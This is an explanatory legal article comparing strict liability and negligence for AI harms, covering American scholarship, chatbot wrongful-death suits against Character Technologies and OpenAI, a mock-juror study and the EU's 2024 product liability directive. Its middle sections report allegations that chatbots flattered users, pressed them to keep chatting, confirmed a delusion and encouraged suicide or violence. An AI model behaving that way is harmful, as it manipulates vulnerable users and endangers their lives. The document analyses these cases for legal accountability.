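# Product liability for AI harms: strict liability versus negligence

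## What is product liability, and why apply it to AI?

Product liability is the branch of civil law under which manufacturers and sellers pay for injuries and property damage that their products cause. Either the buyer or a third party may sue, according to the Congressional Research Service's overview of the American rules, *Products Liability* (2014). In the United States, most product liability law is state law, so the details vary. Judges developed much of it case by case, and legislatures have added to it and cut parts back.

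Product liability law developed around cars, bottles and drugs. John Villasenor, who teaches engineering and law at the University of California, Los Angeles, made an early case for applying it to artificial intelligence in 2019, in Brookings' *Products liability law as a way to address AI harms*. He thinks courts can adapt product liability to AI injuries without "a whole new set of laws". He uses an imagined product to explain the law.

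### One machine, several lawsuits

Villasenor imagines a company that sells an AI system for finding abnormalities in MRI scans, so that medical staff can review them faster. In his first version of the case, the system works well on images above a certain resolution but poorly on those below it, and the company doesn't tell its customers. A hospital uses a low-resolution scan, and a patient is misdiagnosed. Villasenor sees grounds for two claims. One is negligence, or failure to take reasonable care, because manufacturers must make products that are safe in reasonably foreseeable use, and someone was likely to use the system on a low-resolution scan. The other is failure to warn, which is the claim that a product lacked adequate instructions or warnings about its risks.

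Suppose the system keeps learning from the thousands of scans it reads, and gets better at spotting some abnormalities but much worse at spotting others. A patient whose illness it has become worse at spotting could allege a design defect, meaning a danger in the design itself and therefore in every copy. She would argue that the original designers could and should have built a system that got better at detecting one disease without getting worse at detecting another.

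In the last version, the company tells customers that the system will also learn from radiologists who independently review a random sample of the images. Through an oversight, the company never builds that feature, and accuracy improves more slowly than it would have. Villasenor thinks this could support claims of misrepresentation and of manufacturing defect, which is a departure of the product from its intended design. The manufacturing label is debatable because the textbook case is a single bad unit, such as a soda bottle with a hairline crack, while this omission affects every copy. The label fits only if a court treats the promised version as the intended design. The patient would also have to show that the missing feedback would have prevented her own misdiagnosis, which is hard to prove when the omission only slowed the system's improvement. She might also have a contract claim for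 breach of warranty if the company's marketing made assurances that turned out to be false.

### What the patient has to prove

How hard the patient's task is depends on which rule of liability the court applies. Three of them matter in the debate over AI.

| Rule | Carelessness | Defect in the product | Causation and harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Negligence | Must prove | No separate proof needed | Must prove |
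| Strict product liability | Need not prove | Must prove | Must prove |
| Liability for abnormally dangerous activities | Need not prove | Need not prove | Must prove |

Under negligence, the patient must show what the company did wrong. Perhaps it never tested its system on coarse images, or tested it and didn't disclose the results. Either way, the proof is probably in the company's files.

Strict liability drops that requirement. Hyperdimensional's *How Should AI Liability Work? (Part I)* gives the example of a neighbour's dog that gets through the fence and damages a car. The neighbour pays, no matter how well the fence was built. Strict product liability applies a version of this idea to makers and sellers. The classic text is section 402A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts, which the American Law Institute adopted in 1965. The Institute is a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars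 whose Restatements are non-binding summaries of the law that courts often follow. Under section 402A, which CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition* reprints, a seller is liable for a defective and unreasonably dangerous product even if the seller took "all possible care".

Despite its name, strict product liability applies only if the product is defective. Open Casebook describes a driver named Jenner who crashed into a family's bike shop. Nothing suggested a fault in his car, so the family had no defect on which to base a claim. Similarly, if an AI system that reads MRI scans misses a tumour, someone must still show a flaw in the system, because good radiologists miss tumours too.

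Liability for abnormally dangerous activities requires neither carelessness nor a defect. A firm that blasts rock must pay for the neighbours' broken windows even if its crew did everything right and the explosives worked perfectly. If a court treated an AI system the same way, the patient would need to prove only that the system caused her harm.

How strict the product rule is depends on the kind of defect. Under the Institute's third Restatement, issued in 1998, a manufacturer is liable for a manufacturing defect however careful it was. But a design is defective only if a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the foreseeable risks, and a missing warning makes a product defective only if a reasonable warning would have reduced them. These two tests use the negligence concepts of reasonableness and foreseeability. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, reports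 in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that few courts have adopted the alternative-design requirement, but most weigh a design's risks against its benefits and judge warnings by their reasonableness. So of the MRI patient's product claims, only the doubtful one about a manufacturing defect would get the full benefit of strict liability.

### Villasenor's argument

When a driverless car's computer decides to turn at a particular instant, Villasenor traces that decision to choices that companies made, and he holds those companies responsible. This account of the causes is hard to dispute, but it doesn't settle who should pay for the harm, since even a perfectly careful company makes choices.

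His argument depends more on his next premise, that companies sell learning as a benefit. They advertise that the system will improve, and they price it accordingly. He concludes that they must also accept the risk that it will learn something harmful, even where that happens "against all expectations". This is a fairness argument for strict liability, and it goes further than much of existing law. A company that could not have foreseen the change was not negligent, and under the 1998 Restatement, unforeseeable risks do not make a design defective. A court would need the older, broader version of strict liability, or a new rule, to reach the result he wants.

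He also thinks judges have mostly coped with the novel product questions that new technologies have kept bringing to court since the middle of the twentieth century. In Sharkey's account, an injured person in the nineteenth century could generally sue only a seller with whom he had a contract. The car brought an end to that rule. In *MacPherson v. Buick*, in 1916, New York's highest court let an injured motorist sue the manufacturer, although he had bought the car from a dealer. The MRI patient, who bought nothing from the AI company, depends on this change to sue it. When mass production later put factory processes out of customers' sight, judges introduced strict liability. When lawsuits shifted from broken units to dangerous designs, courts moved back towards weighing risks and benefits.

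Villasenor therefore concludes that AI requires adapting existing law, not creating a new body of law. History partly supports him, but *MacPherson* and section 402A, about half a century apart, made large changes to who could sue and what they had to prove, so adapting existing law can involve a good deal of new law. Villasenor's own example is that courts weighing a design's risks and benefits would have to consider both the human-written parts and the alternatives available to the system as it updated itself after sale. Weil (2026), in *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short*, is more critical of the existing rules and calls for three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct and for catastrophic risks.

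### Four excuses

Villasenor expects a company in court to deny that its system is flawed. If that fails, he expects it to argue that the flaw arose after the sale and that the blame lies elsewhere.

It might blame the AI itself. He rejects this because he thinks whoever profits from a system's learning takes on the risk of it. California has since adopted a similar rule. The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025), now part of the state's Civil Code, bars defendants from claiming as a defence that the AI acted autonomously. The statute only removes that defence, so the patient still has to prove negligence or a defect.

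Villasenor argues that companies generally can't avoid responsibility for an AI system's harms by blaming the data. He says they should anticipate the data the system will encounter in foreseeable use and build guardrails so that it doesn't learn the wrong lesson. He makes an exception when someone deliberately feeds the system data to corrupt it. The saboteur is then responsible, though the company may share the blame if it failed to protect the system against reasonably foreseeable manipulation.

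A company can sometimes avoid or reduce its liability by showing that the user misused the product. A driver who crashes at twice the speed limit cannot blame the carmaker, and someone who applies an AI system in a clearly inappropriate way will bear some or all of the responsibility. The company cannot use this defense against people who used the system in foreseeable ways and inadvertently taught it something harmful. Many disputes will fall between these cases. For example, whether a hospital misuses the MRI reader by giving it a low-resolution scan surely depends on what the company told the hospital about resolution.

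Villasenor offers no comparable rule for the supply chain. The firm that sold the product may have bought a software component from a second firm, which licensed code from a third. He writes that determining each firm's responsibility will take technical analysis and a reading of the contracts, including any promises by one firm to cover another's losses. That may be enough to divide liability among the companies, but it helps the patient less, since she has to work out whom to sue.

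Sharkey goes further and suggests that the developer of a foundation model, a general-purpose model on which other firms build, may be liable for supplying a defective part, since courts already apply strict product liability to component makers. She also relies on *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that the maker of a "bare metal" turbine could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos parts that another company supplied. By analogy, the maker of an image generator who learns that people are retraining it on child sexual abuse material might have a duty to warn or to build safeguards. She presents this only as a possibility, and her caution seems right, because the equipment in *DeVries* needed the added parts to work, whereas an image generator works without abusive retraining.

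### What the argument takes for granted

Villasenor does not consider whether an AI system is a product. In *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Yale law professor Ketan Ramakrishnan finds that no state court has clearly settled whether software is a product or a service, and that ordinary negligence is the only kind of tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers.

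Villasenor's description of strict liability also understates what plaintiffs must prove in Texas. He says a consumer need not identify where in the design or manufacturing process the defect arose. In *Ford Motor Co. v. Ledesma* (2007), which CALI reprints, a nearly new pickup truck lurched, hit two parked cars and ended up with its rear axle assembly apart. The owner said the axle had failed and caused the crash, while Ford said the crash had broken the axle. A jury awarded the owner $215,380, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the judge had not told the jurors that they must find a departure from Ford's own specifications. In Texas, a malfunction alone is generally not enough, and the plaintiff must identify a specific defect and rule out other causes. That is hard to do when the product is an AI model whose output its own developers may be unable to explain.

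Other states differ. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court declined to adopt the 1998 Restatement. Ramakrishnan points to a "malfunction doctrine" in product law that lets a jury infer a defect from the way a product failed, which is much closer to what Villasenor describes. By contrast, a subcommittee of the Louisiana State Law Institute, which drafts law reforms for that state, considered adapting existing liability rules to software and AI but decided against it, partly because it thought those rules covered "a mere subset of negligence". It drafted an article on developers' standard of care instead. Whether Villasenor's version of strict liability applies to a patient's claim therefore depends on which court hears it.

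The paper is also dated in its focus on systems that rewrite themselves after sale. Such systems fit product law poorly because the 1998 Restatement defines defects as of the time of sale, and section 402A covers only products that reach the user without substantial change. Developers of most large models today train them, release them and later replace them with new versions, so a flaw is usually present at release. Companies therefore have a weaker case than in 2019 for blaming flaws on post-sale learning. But foundation models raise a new difficulty. A court can ask whether an MRI reader does its one job safely, but it is much less clear what safe performance would mean for a foundation model across everything people do with it.

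### Sharkey's case for looking at the product

Sharkey reaches much the same conclusion as Villasenor by a different argument. She wants courts to focus more on defects in the AI product and less on its developers' "often-opaque" practices. In the MRI case, the patient's lawyer would test how the system performs on coarse scans, without having to reconstruct what the engineers knew. Companies that expect to pay for avoidable harm would then test more and add safeguards before release. This approach is attractive, but Sharkey overstates how much it differs from negligence, because a court that weighs a design's risks against those of a feasible alternative is again asking what the developers could have done.

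Sharkey's more distinctive argument is that lawsuits bring out information about hazards. New dangers in a drug often emerge only after a much larger and more varied group of people has taken it than took part in the trials. The US Food and Drug Administration has limited resources to monitor some 11,000 drugs, and lawsuits help by uncovering hazards and pushing manufacturers to disclose them. Sharkey expects the same of AI. Product law can impose duties to test and warn that continue after the sale, so testing a model before release and documenting the tests would not be enough. She eventually wants official review before release as well, as there is for drugs. Until then, lawsuits would serve as a stopgap and give regulators the facts they need to write rules.

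Liability may also have the opposite effect. In an abstract posted on Legal Theory Blog, *Celone et al. on Architecting Candor* (2026), Michael Celone and colleagues argue that companies that investigate incidents write down less about the causes because those records can be used against them in lawsuits. Ramakrishnan similarly worries that the threat of lawsuits will discourage frontier developers from investigating and disclosing new risks. The drug comparison doesn't really answer this concern, because drug companies run trials and update their labels to meet a regulator's requirements, in addition to facing lawsuits. AI had no such regulator in 2024, as Sharkey acknowledged. California and New York have since passed laws that require developers of the most advanced models to report incidents, which should help, though only for those developers.

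### The American Law Institute's project

Villasenor concedes that a body of case law on AI products will take "many years" to develop and that some courts will make mistakes. He suggested that the American Law Institute or a similar organisation publish model principles for AI product liability to speed up the process and keep state laws from diverging.

Five years later the Institute began a project close to this. According to the American Law Institute's *ALI Launches Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (2024), its Council approved the project in October 2024 and made Mark Geistfeld of New York University the reporter, the scholar who leads the drafting. He explained that there were too few decided cases to restate. The Institute therefore chose to produce what it calls Principles, which are written mainly for legislatures, agencies and private bodies but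 can guide courts where little law exists. The project covers bodily injury and property damage, but not defamation, privacy or copyright.

It is similar in spirit to Villasenor's suggestion but broader in scope, because it covers civil liability generally and does not assume that AI is a product. Ballard Spahr's *Today's Podcast Episode* (2026), a law firm's summary of an interview with Geistfeld, reports that he aims to find "what existing law, properly adapted to this new technology, would require".

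The two reporters may disagree about which rule to choose. Ramakrishnan, who has joined Geistfeld, defends negligence as the main basis of liability for foundation models. The project's page on the ALI Adviser blog, *Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, carries the abstract of *Recovering Strict Products Liability for the Age of AI*, which criticises the 1998 Restatement for effectively discarding section 402A's consumer expectations test. The project's advisers, listed in the American Law Institute's *Principles of the Law, Civil Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, include Sharkey, several judges, and staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

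The American Law Institute's AI project has moved slowly. The ALI Adviser's *October 2025 Council Meeting Update* (2025) does not list AI among the five projects whose drafts the Council approved that month. Judging by the record in the Institute's *ALI Reporter* (2026), no AI draft was put to members for a vote at the May 2026 annual meeting. The Institute scheduled one advisers' meeting for 26 June 2026 to discuss a draft and another for 30 October to discuss a Preliminary Draft. In early December, only members and project participants could read the drafts. The law firm Ballard Spahr expects courts to face these questions long before a final volume appears.

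## Can an injured person in the United States prove that an AI system was defective and caused the harm?

American courts have begun to face this question in lawsuits over chatbots. A person who sues in strict product liability must show that the AI system is a product, which a negligence claim does not require, and must also prove that it was defective and caused the harm.

### Is a chatbot a product?

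One of the most detailed answers so far comes from the U.S. District Court for the Middle District of Florida (2025), in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*. Megan Garcia sued over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer, who was 14 when he began using Character A.I., an app for talking to chatbots that play characters. According to her complaint, he became addicted within a couple of months, fell in love with a character from *Game of Thrones*, quit his basketball team and spent increasing amounts of time alone. His parents took him to a therapist, who didn't know about the app and blamed social media. In February 2024 they confiscated his phone. Five days later he found it, exchanged a few messages with the character, which urged him to come home to her, and then took his own life.

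Judge Anne Conway ruled on a motion to dismiss. At that stage a judge assumes the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would support a valid claim. Her ruling therefore doesn't establish that the app was defective or that it caused Sewell's death.

Character Technologies argued that its app was a service. Florida follows section 402A, which gives cars and chairs as examples of products but never defines the word. Courts have generally refused to treat words and ideas as products, and one rejected a strict liability claim over *Dungeons & Dragons* books for that reason. But a Florida trial court had held that the Lyft app was a product when someone hit by a Lyft driver alleged that the app had distracted the driver. Conway similarly held that Character A.I. is a product so far as Garcia's claims arise from defects in the app, but not so far as they arise from ideas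 or expressions within it.

Garcia complained that the app didn't check users' ages, gave them no way to report problems or exclude indecent content, and used characters with human mannerisms. Conway counted all of these as design, and the sexual conversations and remarks about suicide as content. Design and content are hard to separate here, because the mannerisms included stutters and sounds such as "Uhm", which reach the user only as words. Conway also reasoned that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged design defects. By that reasoning, a lawyer could turn nearly any complaint about a chatbot's words into a complaint about its design.

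Eric Goldman, a law professor who thinks intangible things are never products, calls the distinction "illusory" in his blog post *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed*. He argues that nobody can discuss an app's defects without discussing what the app does. His argument is strong for the mannerisms but weaker for the missing age check, which an expert could test without reading any conversations.

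The company also argued that the First Amendment, which protects free speech, barred all of Garcia's claims because users have a right to receive the chatbot's words. Conway let the company rely on its users' rights, but she was "not prepared to hold" that the output was speech "at this stage". She faulted the company for comparing its chatbots to video-game characters and social media, both of which courts protect, without explaining the similarity. She relied partly on a Supreme Court opinion in which Justice Amy Coney Barrett asked whether any human makes an expressive choice when a language model selects which posts to remove.

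Free-speech advocates objected. The Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression (FIRE) filed a brief, described in its *Garcia v. Character Technologies, Inc*, arguing that AI output deserves the same protection as expression created with any other tool. Goldman thinks words strung together are speech by definition, and that the only open question is who is speaking. The advocates may well win this point on appeal in a later case. If they do, that will weaken claims about what a chatbot wrote much more than claims about missing age checks, although Goldman considers app design a form of expression too.

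Conway dismissed only one of Garcia's claims, for intentional infliction of emotional distress. Conway let the negligence claim proceed even though Florida law usually imposes a duty to prevent another person's suicide only on someone with custody of that person, such as a hospital. Garcia conceded that the companies had no custody of her son. Conway relied instead on a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk to others and can control it must take precautions. The complaint alleged that, before the founders left Google to start the company, Google employees had warned that people might read too much meaning into a chatbot's words. In July 2025 the court refused to allow an immediate appeal, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026).

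The plaintiffs in *K.G.M. v. Meta*, a California case about addictive social media, won on negligence. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* explains that the judge dismissed all four product liability claims before trial. The judge held that platforms are services because they are intangible, and thought negligence "better suited" to the new technology. The plaintiffs therefore had to prove that the companies were careless, and in March 2026 a jury found Meta and YouTube negligent.

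Other judges have treated similar software differently. In *Neville v. Snap*, about teenagers who bought fentanyl through Snapchat, a California judge called the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy" and let the product claims proceed. The federal court handling many of the social media cases looks at each feature separately. A third court found Facebook "more akin to a service". SCOCAblog argues that platforms are products because a company builds one set of features and supplies it to everyone, whereas a lawyer or doctor tailors a service to each client. This argument applies fairly well to chatbots, because the same model generates the responses for every user, even though the responses differ.

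In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) is confident that general legal principles can govern AI without new statutes. *K.G.M.* partly supports this view, because the court applied an old doctrine to a new technology. But courts are split over what counts as a product, so two people harmed in the same way may have different claims, even within California.

Twelve suits against OpenAI may bring a clearer answer. In the San Francisco Superior Court's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), Judge Stephen Murphy ordered on 3 February that they proceed together. One is *Raine*, brought by the parents of Adam Raine, who began using ChatGPT as a study aid in September 2024 and died by suicide in April 2025, aged 16, according to the law firm Tyson & Mendes' page *Raine v. OpenAI*. The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026) notes that five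 of the eight cases discussed in the plaintiffs' motion are wrongful-death claims.

Murphy's order paused the cases until a trial judge took over and barred further challenges to the complaints in the meantime. The parties would normally begin disputing whether ChatGPT is a product or a service in those challenges. The proceeding's title calls ChatGPT a product, but OpenAI's filings call it a "software-based service", and in May 2026 the National Law Review still treated the dispute as yet to come. Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*, report that lawyers filed four more suits in San Francisco on 14 October and expected them to join the group. Eight state attorneys general announced their own suits the same day, mainly over OpenAI's claims that its products were safe.

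### Is it defective?

If a court accepts that a chatbot is a product, the injured person will usually allege a design defect, for which American courts have two main tests. Suppose a teenager tells a chatbot over several hours that he is thinking of harming himself, and the chatbot continues the conversation instead of ending it and giving him a crisis line number. He then hurts himself, and his family sues.

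Under the consumer-expectations test, a design is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user would expect. The parents in *Raine* rely on this test, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* (2026). The teenager's family would argue that people expect a homework helper to stop and direct a child in danger to help, especially if the company advertises its safety. The company would reply that ordinary people have no settled expectations about what a chatbot should do in a crisis, and that some would want it to keep listening. The *K.G.M.* judge refused to apply either test to social media because everyone uses it differently. The family's case would be much easier if the chatbot had encouraged the boy, since hardly anyone expects that.

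Under the risk-utility test, which California calls risk-benefit, a design is defective if its risks outweigh its benefits, and courts usually compare it with a feasible safer alternative. The family might propose software that detects talk of self-harm, closes the chat and displays a crisis number. The company would point out that this would also cut off novelists, nurses and people describing something that happened years ago. Worse, it might leave a desperate person alone. The family's lawyers would have to choose their alternative carefully, because a design that keeps the conversation open but steers it firmly towards human help might be both safer and less intrusive.

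States differ on who has to prove whether a design was defective. The 1998 Restatement puts the burden on the plaintiff. In California, since *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978), the plaintiff need only show that the design caused the injury, and the company must then prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. This helps the plaintiff considerably when the company holds most of the evidence.

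Where the family has to prove that a safer design was possible, suing for negligence instead of strict liability would change little, since both sides would call much the same experts and argue over the same test results. The two claims would lead to different results mainly when the company had no good reason to know of the danger, for example if its safeguards weakened in long conversations and reasonable testing hadn't revealed this. That company could defeat a negligence claim but might still lose a strict liability claim under the consumer-expectations test.

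It is also harder to prove that a safer alternative existed when the product is an AI model. The National Law Review quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a generative model chooses one word over another. Nobody can point to the line of code that produced a particular sentence, the way an engineer can point to a bolt that should have been thicker.

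This problem affects some alleged defects more than others. The plaintiffs' motion in the San Francisco Superior Court lists a memory that stores intimate details, human-like mannerisms, excessive flattery, pressure to keep chatting, and round-the-clock availability. An expert can switch off the memory or limit the hours and compare the results. Flattery is harder to test because it comes from the model's training, so the alternative may be a differently trained model that somebody would have to build. Even then, the model's answers vary from one run to the next, so the expert would need to replay the conversation many times on both versions and count how often each gives a dangerous response.

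### Did the defect cause the harm?

Such a test could prove that a design was defective without proving factual causation, the requirement that the harm would not have happened without the defect. Suppose the chatbot gives a dangerous answer in 4 replays out of 100, and the safer design does so in 1. The safer design prevents three out of four dangerous answers, so it probably would have prevented the one the teenager received. If instead the safer design fails in 3 replays out of 100, it prevents only one in four. The family would then fail to meet the usual standard of proof, which is "more likely than not," even though the company could have sold a safer chatbot. This arithmetic holds only if the replays resemble the real conversation, which is doubtful if that conversation lasted for months. The European Union's 2024 directive eases this kind of difficulty with presumptions of defect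 and causation.

The family must then connect the dangerous answer to the injury. Suicide rarely has a single cause, and Sewell Setzer's therapist had diagnosed anxiety and a mood disorder. A company can argue that the illness would have led to the same result. The family must show that the person would probably have lived without the defect, but not that the chatbot was the only cause. According to McGuireWoods' *When AI Allegedly Goes Wrong* (2025), the parents of Zane Shamblin, who was 23, claim that ChatGPT caused his mental illness as well as his suicide after an upgrade to the GPT-4o model. If they prove that, the illness becomes part of the harm instead of a competing explanation for it.

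Chat logs give these families unusually good evidence of what happened. *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots* recounts that Shamblin told ChatGPT on his last morning that it was time to end his life, and the chatbot replied with an affectionate farewell. But no one can tell from the logs what he would have done if the chatbot had urged him to call someone.

A failure-to-warn claim may be easier to prove, at least for the parents of a minor. Garcia alleged that she would have kept her son off the app if she had known its dangers, and the Florida federal court accepted this as enough for the claim to proceed. At trial, a parent in her position would have to persuade a jury that she would have seen a warning and acted on it.

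The plaintiff must separately prove proximate cause, which means that the defect was closely enough connected to the harm, and the harm foreseeable enough, to justify liability. Another person's deliberate act can break that connection if the company had no reason to expect it. The plaintiff faces this difficulty in *Joshi v. OpenAI*, a suit in federal court in Florida on behalf of a victim of the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University. The suit alleges that ChatGPT encouraged the shooting. OpenAI has asked the court to dismiss the case, arguing that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn that could have prevented the attack, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*.

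The case should depend largely on what the gunman typed. OpenAI will struggle to call the attack unforeseeable if he described a plan, but its defence is strong if he asked only questions that thousands of harmless people ask. Factual causation also depends on what the chatbot told him. He could probably have found facts elsewhere, but encouragement from something he trusted would have been harder to replace.

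The deaths of Suzanne Adams and her son, Stein-Erik Soelberg, raise both kinds of causation question. Soelberg killed his mother and then himself in August 2025, allegedly after ChatGPT confirmed his delusion that she was spying on him. Her estate's suit against OpenAI is in state court and is one of the twelve coordinated cases, while his estate sued in federal court. The Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) reports that both suits plead strict liability and negligence.

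OpenAI asked federal judge Richard Seeborg to dismiss or pause the son's case because of the parallel state case. He refused on 13 April 2026, without deciding whether ChatGPT was defective. The Answer San Diego's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide* quotes him as saying that whether ChatGPT encouraged harm to others in a way that caused the mother's death is "not necessarily coextensive" with whether it encouraged self-harm in a way that caused the son's. One estate could therefore win and the other lose on the same chat logs.

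### When several parties share the blame

Causation becomes more complicated when several companies helped build the system. Garcia sued Google as well as Character Technologies, alleging that Google had made a component of the app. The Florida federal court said a component maker is liable if its component was defective and caused the harm, or if it was substantially involved in integrating the component into a product that became defective as a result. The claim would have failed if Garcia had alleged only that the app used technology similar to what Google had published. But Garcia also alleged that Google had contributed intellectual property and AI technology, and had supplied computing power without which the app could not have existed, so Judge Conway let the claim proceed.

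Goldman worries that this could make any company that supplies a language model strictly liable for whatever others build with it. The ruling doesn't go that far, because it relied on Google's unusually close involvement. A developer that sells the same access to every customer has a better defence, unless the model itself is defective, a possibility Sharkey raises.

A jury that finds several parties at fault generally has to divide the fault between them in percentages. Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied how people do this when an AI system is involved. They recruited 199 Americans online as mock jurors and gave each two of four invented cases: a fake kidnapping that used a cloned voice, a harmful weight-loss plan, a leaked manuscript, and lost business data. Participants first divided the fault between the victim, the company that deployed the AI, the person who used it, and the AI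 system. The researchers then told them that an AI system is not a legal person and can't bear fault, and asked them to divide the fault again.

Of the 190 participants who passed the attention checks in both cases, 69 (36%) blamed the AI system in at least one case. When they had to reassign that blame, they often gave some of it to the victim or the user. One participant first assigned 10% of the fault to the victim, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the user and 15% to the AI. Moving the AI's share to the deployer would have raised the deployer's share to 55%. The participant instead assigned 25% to the victim, 30% to the deployer and 45% to the user. In a state that reduces damages by the victim's share of fault, this change would cut the award for a $100,000 injury from $90,000 to $75,000.

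How common this is depends on the measure. Among the 97 answers that blamed the AI, 71 (73%) moved at least part of that blame to the victim or user. But this figure counts as "leakage" any answer in which the deployer doesn't take over the AI's whole share, and whether the deployer should do so is disputed. If raising everyone else's share in proportion doesn't count as leakage, the figure falls to 26 of 95 (27%). The lower figure is better evidence of a real shift in blame, but it still needs some caution because the researchers wrote two of the four cases so that the deployer did not contribute to the harm. The study also had no case of suicide or violence, and its participants did not deliberate together as real jurors do.

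Still, the study points to a gap in the rules against blaming the AI. Villasenor would bar companies from blaming it, and California's statute already does, but neither rule stops jurors from shifting the AI's share of the blame onto the victim. In some states, a victim who bears half the fault recovers nothing.

In the last part of the experiment, Nguyen and colleagues taught some participants about rules of this kind to see whether they would adjust their percentages to help the victim. Only 10 of their 258 answers crossed the relevant threshold, compared with 3 of 131 in the group that had not learned about the rules. The researchers propose making careless deployers and users of generative AI jointly and severally liable, so that a victim could collect the full award from whichever of them has money. This would help when jurors shift the AI's blame to a user who can't pay, but not in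 the 23 answers, about a quarter of those assigning blame to the AI, in which the blame moved to the victim alone.

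## What does the European Union's 2024 directive change?

American courts disagree about whether a chatbot is a product, but European legislators have settled the question by statute. *Directive (EU) 2024/2853 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and lists software among the products. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. The first published text applied the new rules to products placed on the market after 9 December and kept the old rules for those placed on the market before that date, so neither set would have covered products launched on 9 December itself. A correction in May 2026 closed this gap.

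A directive sets out what national laws must contain, and each of the 27 member states has to pass its own law to implement it. Article 3 bars them from making these laws stricter or more lenient than the directive, except where it allows them to.

### Software counts, information does not

Recital 13 of the European Union directive, an explanatory paragraph that precedes its articles, names AI systems as an example of software. The directive applies whether the software runs on the user's device or in the cloud, and whether or not the company supplies it as a service. OpenAI's description of ChatGPT as a "software-based service" would therefore be no defence in Europe.

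The same recital excludes information, such as the content of an e-book. This exclusion probably doesn't cover a chatbot's answers, though a company might argue that it does. An e-book's text is already written, whereas a chatbot produces its answer by running software, and the recital gives "causing damage through its execution" as a reason for covering software. The company's argument would also exclude a system that reads MRI scans, because it delivers its findings as information, and it is hard to believe that the drafters meant to leave such a system out. Recitals guide judges but don't bind them, and the definition of a product in Article 4 contains no exception for information.

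Courts will probably distinguish a flaw in the software, such as a missing safeguard for users in crisis, from an error in text that the chatbot only passes on, such as a page from a faulty medical handbook. Judge Conway drew a similar distinction in *Garcia* between the app and the ideas expressed in it, and this one will be just as hard to apply.

The directive also excludes free and open-source software that people develop or supply outside a commercial activity. Charging a price makes the supply commercial, and so does collecting personal data for anything beyond improving the software's security, compatibility or interoperability. If a company builds a volunteer's defective code into its app, the company is liable, not the volunteer. Giving away an AI model to attract customers for paid services is a harder case, but it looks commercial because supply in the course of business counts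 even when it is free.

### Who pays

The main defendant is the manufacturer, meaning whoever develops the product, has it made, or sells it under their own name. The maker of a defective component is also liable if the manufacturer built the component into the product or agreed to its integration. A foundation model inside another firm's app fits the definition of a component, so the result Sharkey suggests is possible in America follows fairly directly from the European text. The model's developer is not liable if the defect came from the app's design or from the app maker's instructions.

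When the manufacturer is outside the EU, the injured person can also sue the importer or the manufacturer's authorised representative. If neither exists in the EU, she can sue the company that warehouses and ships the product. A distributor becomes liable if it can't name a responsible company in the EU, or its own supplier, within a month of her request. Some online marketplaces are subject to the same rule. These alternative defendants will help less with AI than with physical goods, because a foreign developer that serves its users directly over the internet may have no importer, warehouse or distributor.

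Under the directive, anyone who substantially modifies a product outside the original manufacturer's control and then supplies it is treated as its manufacturer. Product safety law may define which modifications are substantial. If it doesn't, the change must alter the product's performance, purpose or type in a way that the manufacturer's initial risk assessment did not foresee, and it must also create a new hazard, change the existing one or increase the risk. Retraining a general-purpose model to give medical advice could qualify. A hospital that only uses a finished system is not among the defendants the directive lists, so a patient would have to sue it under national law, usually for negligence.

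If several companies are liable for the same harm, the injured person can collect the full amount from any of them. A company also cannot pay less because an outsider, such as a hacker who exploited a weakness in its software, contributed to the harm. Only the injured person's own fault can reduce the award. This removes part of the problem that Nguyen and colleagues found among mock jurors, because shifting the AI's share of the blame to another user would no longer reduce the victim's award, though shifting it to the victim still would.

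### Which losses count

Only human beings can claim for their losses, and only for three kinds of damage:

- death or personal injury, including medically recognised psychological harm;
- damage to property, other than the defective product itself and property used only for work;
- the destruction or corruption of data that the person does not use for work.

The inclusion of psychological harm matters for chatbots. A user whose mental illness a chatbot caused could claim without any bodily injury.

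The directive does not cover pure financial loss, discrimination or breaches of privacy. Someone who loses her savings by following an AI system's investment tip, or loses a job to a biased screening program, has to rely on other laws. The directive does cover wages lost because of an injury, since they result from a kind of damage it lists. Compensation for pain and suffering depends on national law. A company cannot limit its liability in its terms of use, and a member state cannot cap it.

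### What makes software defective

Under Article 7, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that "a person is entitled to expect" or that the law requires. This is close to the American consumer-expectations test, but the court decides what the public at large is entitled to expect, regardless of what users actually expected. The injured person does not have to propose a safer alternative design, although a company may well argue that people are not entitled to expect safety that no design could provide.

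To decide whether a product is defective, the court considers all the circumstances, including how the company presented the product and how people would foreseeably use it. Foreseeable use includes some misuse, such as a child's predictable behaviour or a lapse of concentration. A warning does not excuse a product that is otherwise defective, so a chatbot company cannot escape liability just by adding more disclaimers.

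Two of the listed circumstances were plainly written with software in mind. The first is the effect of a product's ability to keep learning after it goes on the market. Recital 32 adds that when a product can, by design, start behaving in ways nobody expected, its manufacturer should still answer for the resulting harm. Villasenor proposed much the same rule in 2019. The second is cybersecurity. If weak security lets an intruder change the settings of an insulin pump, the pump may be defective even though it worked perfectly until then.

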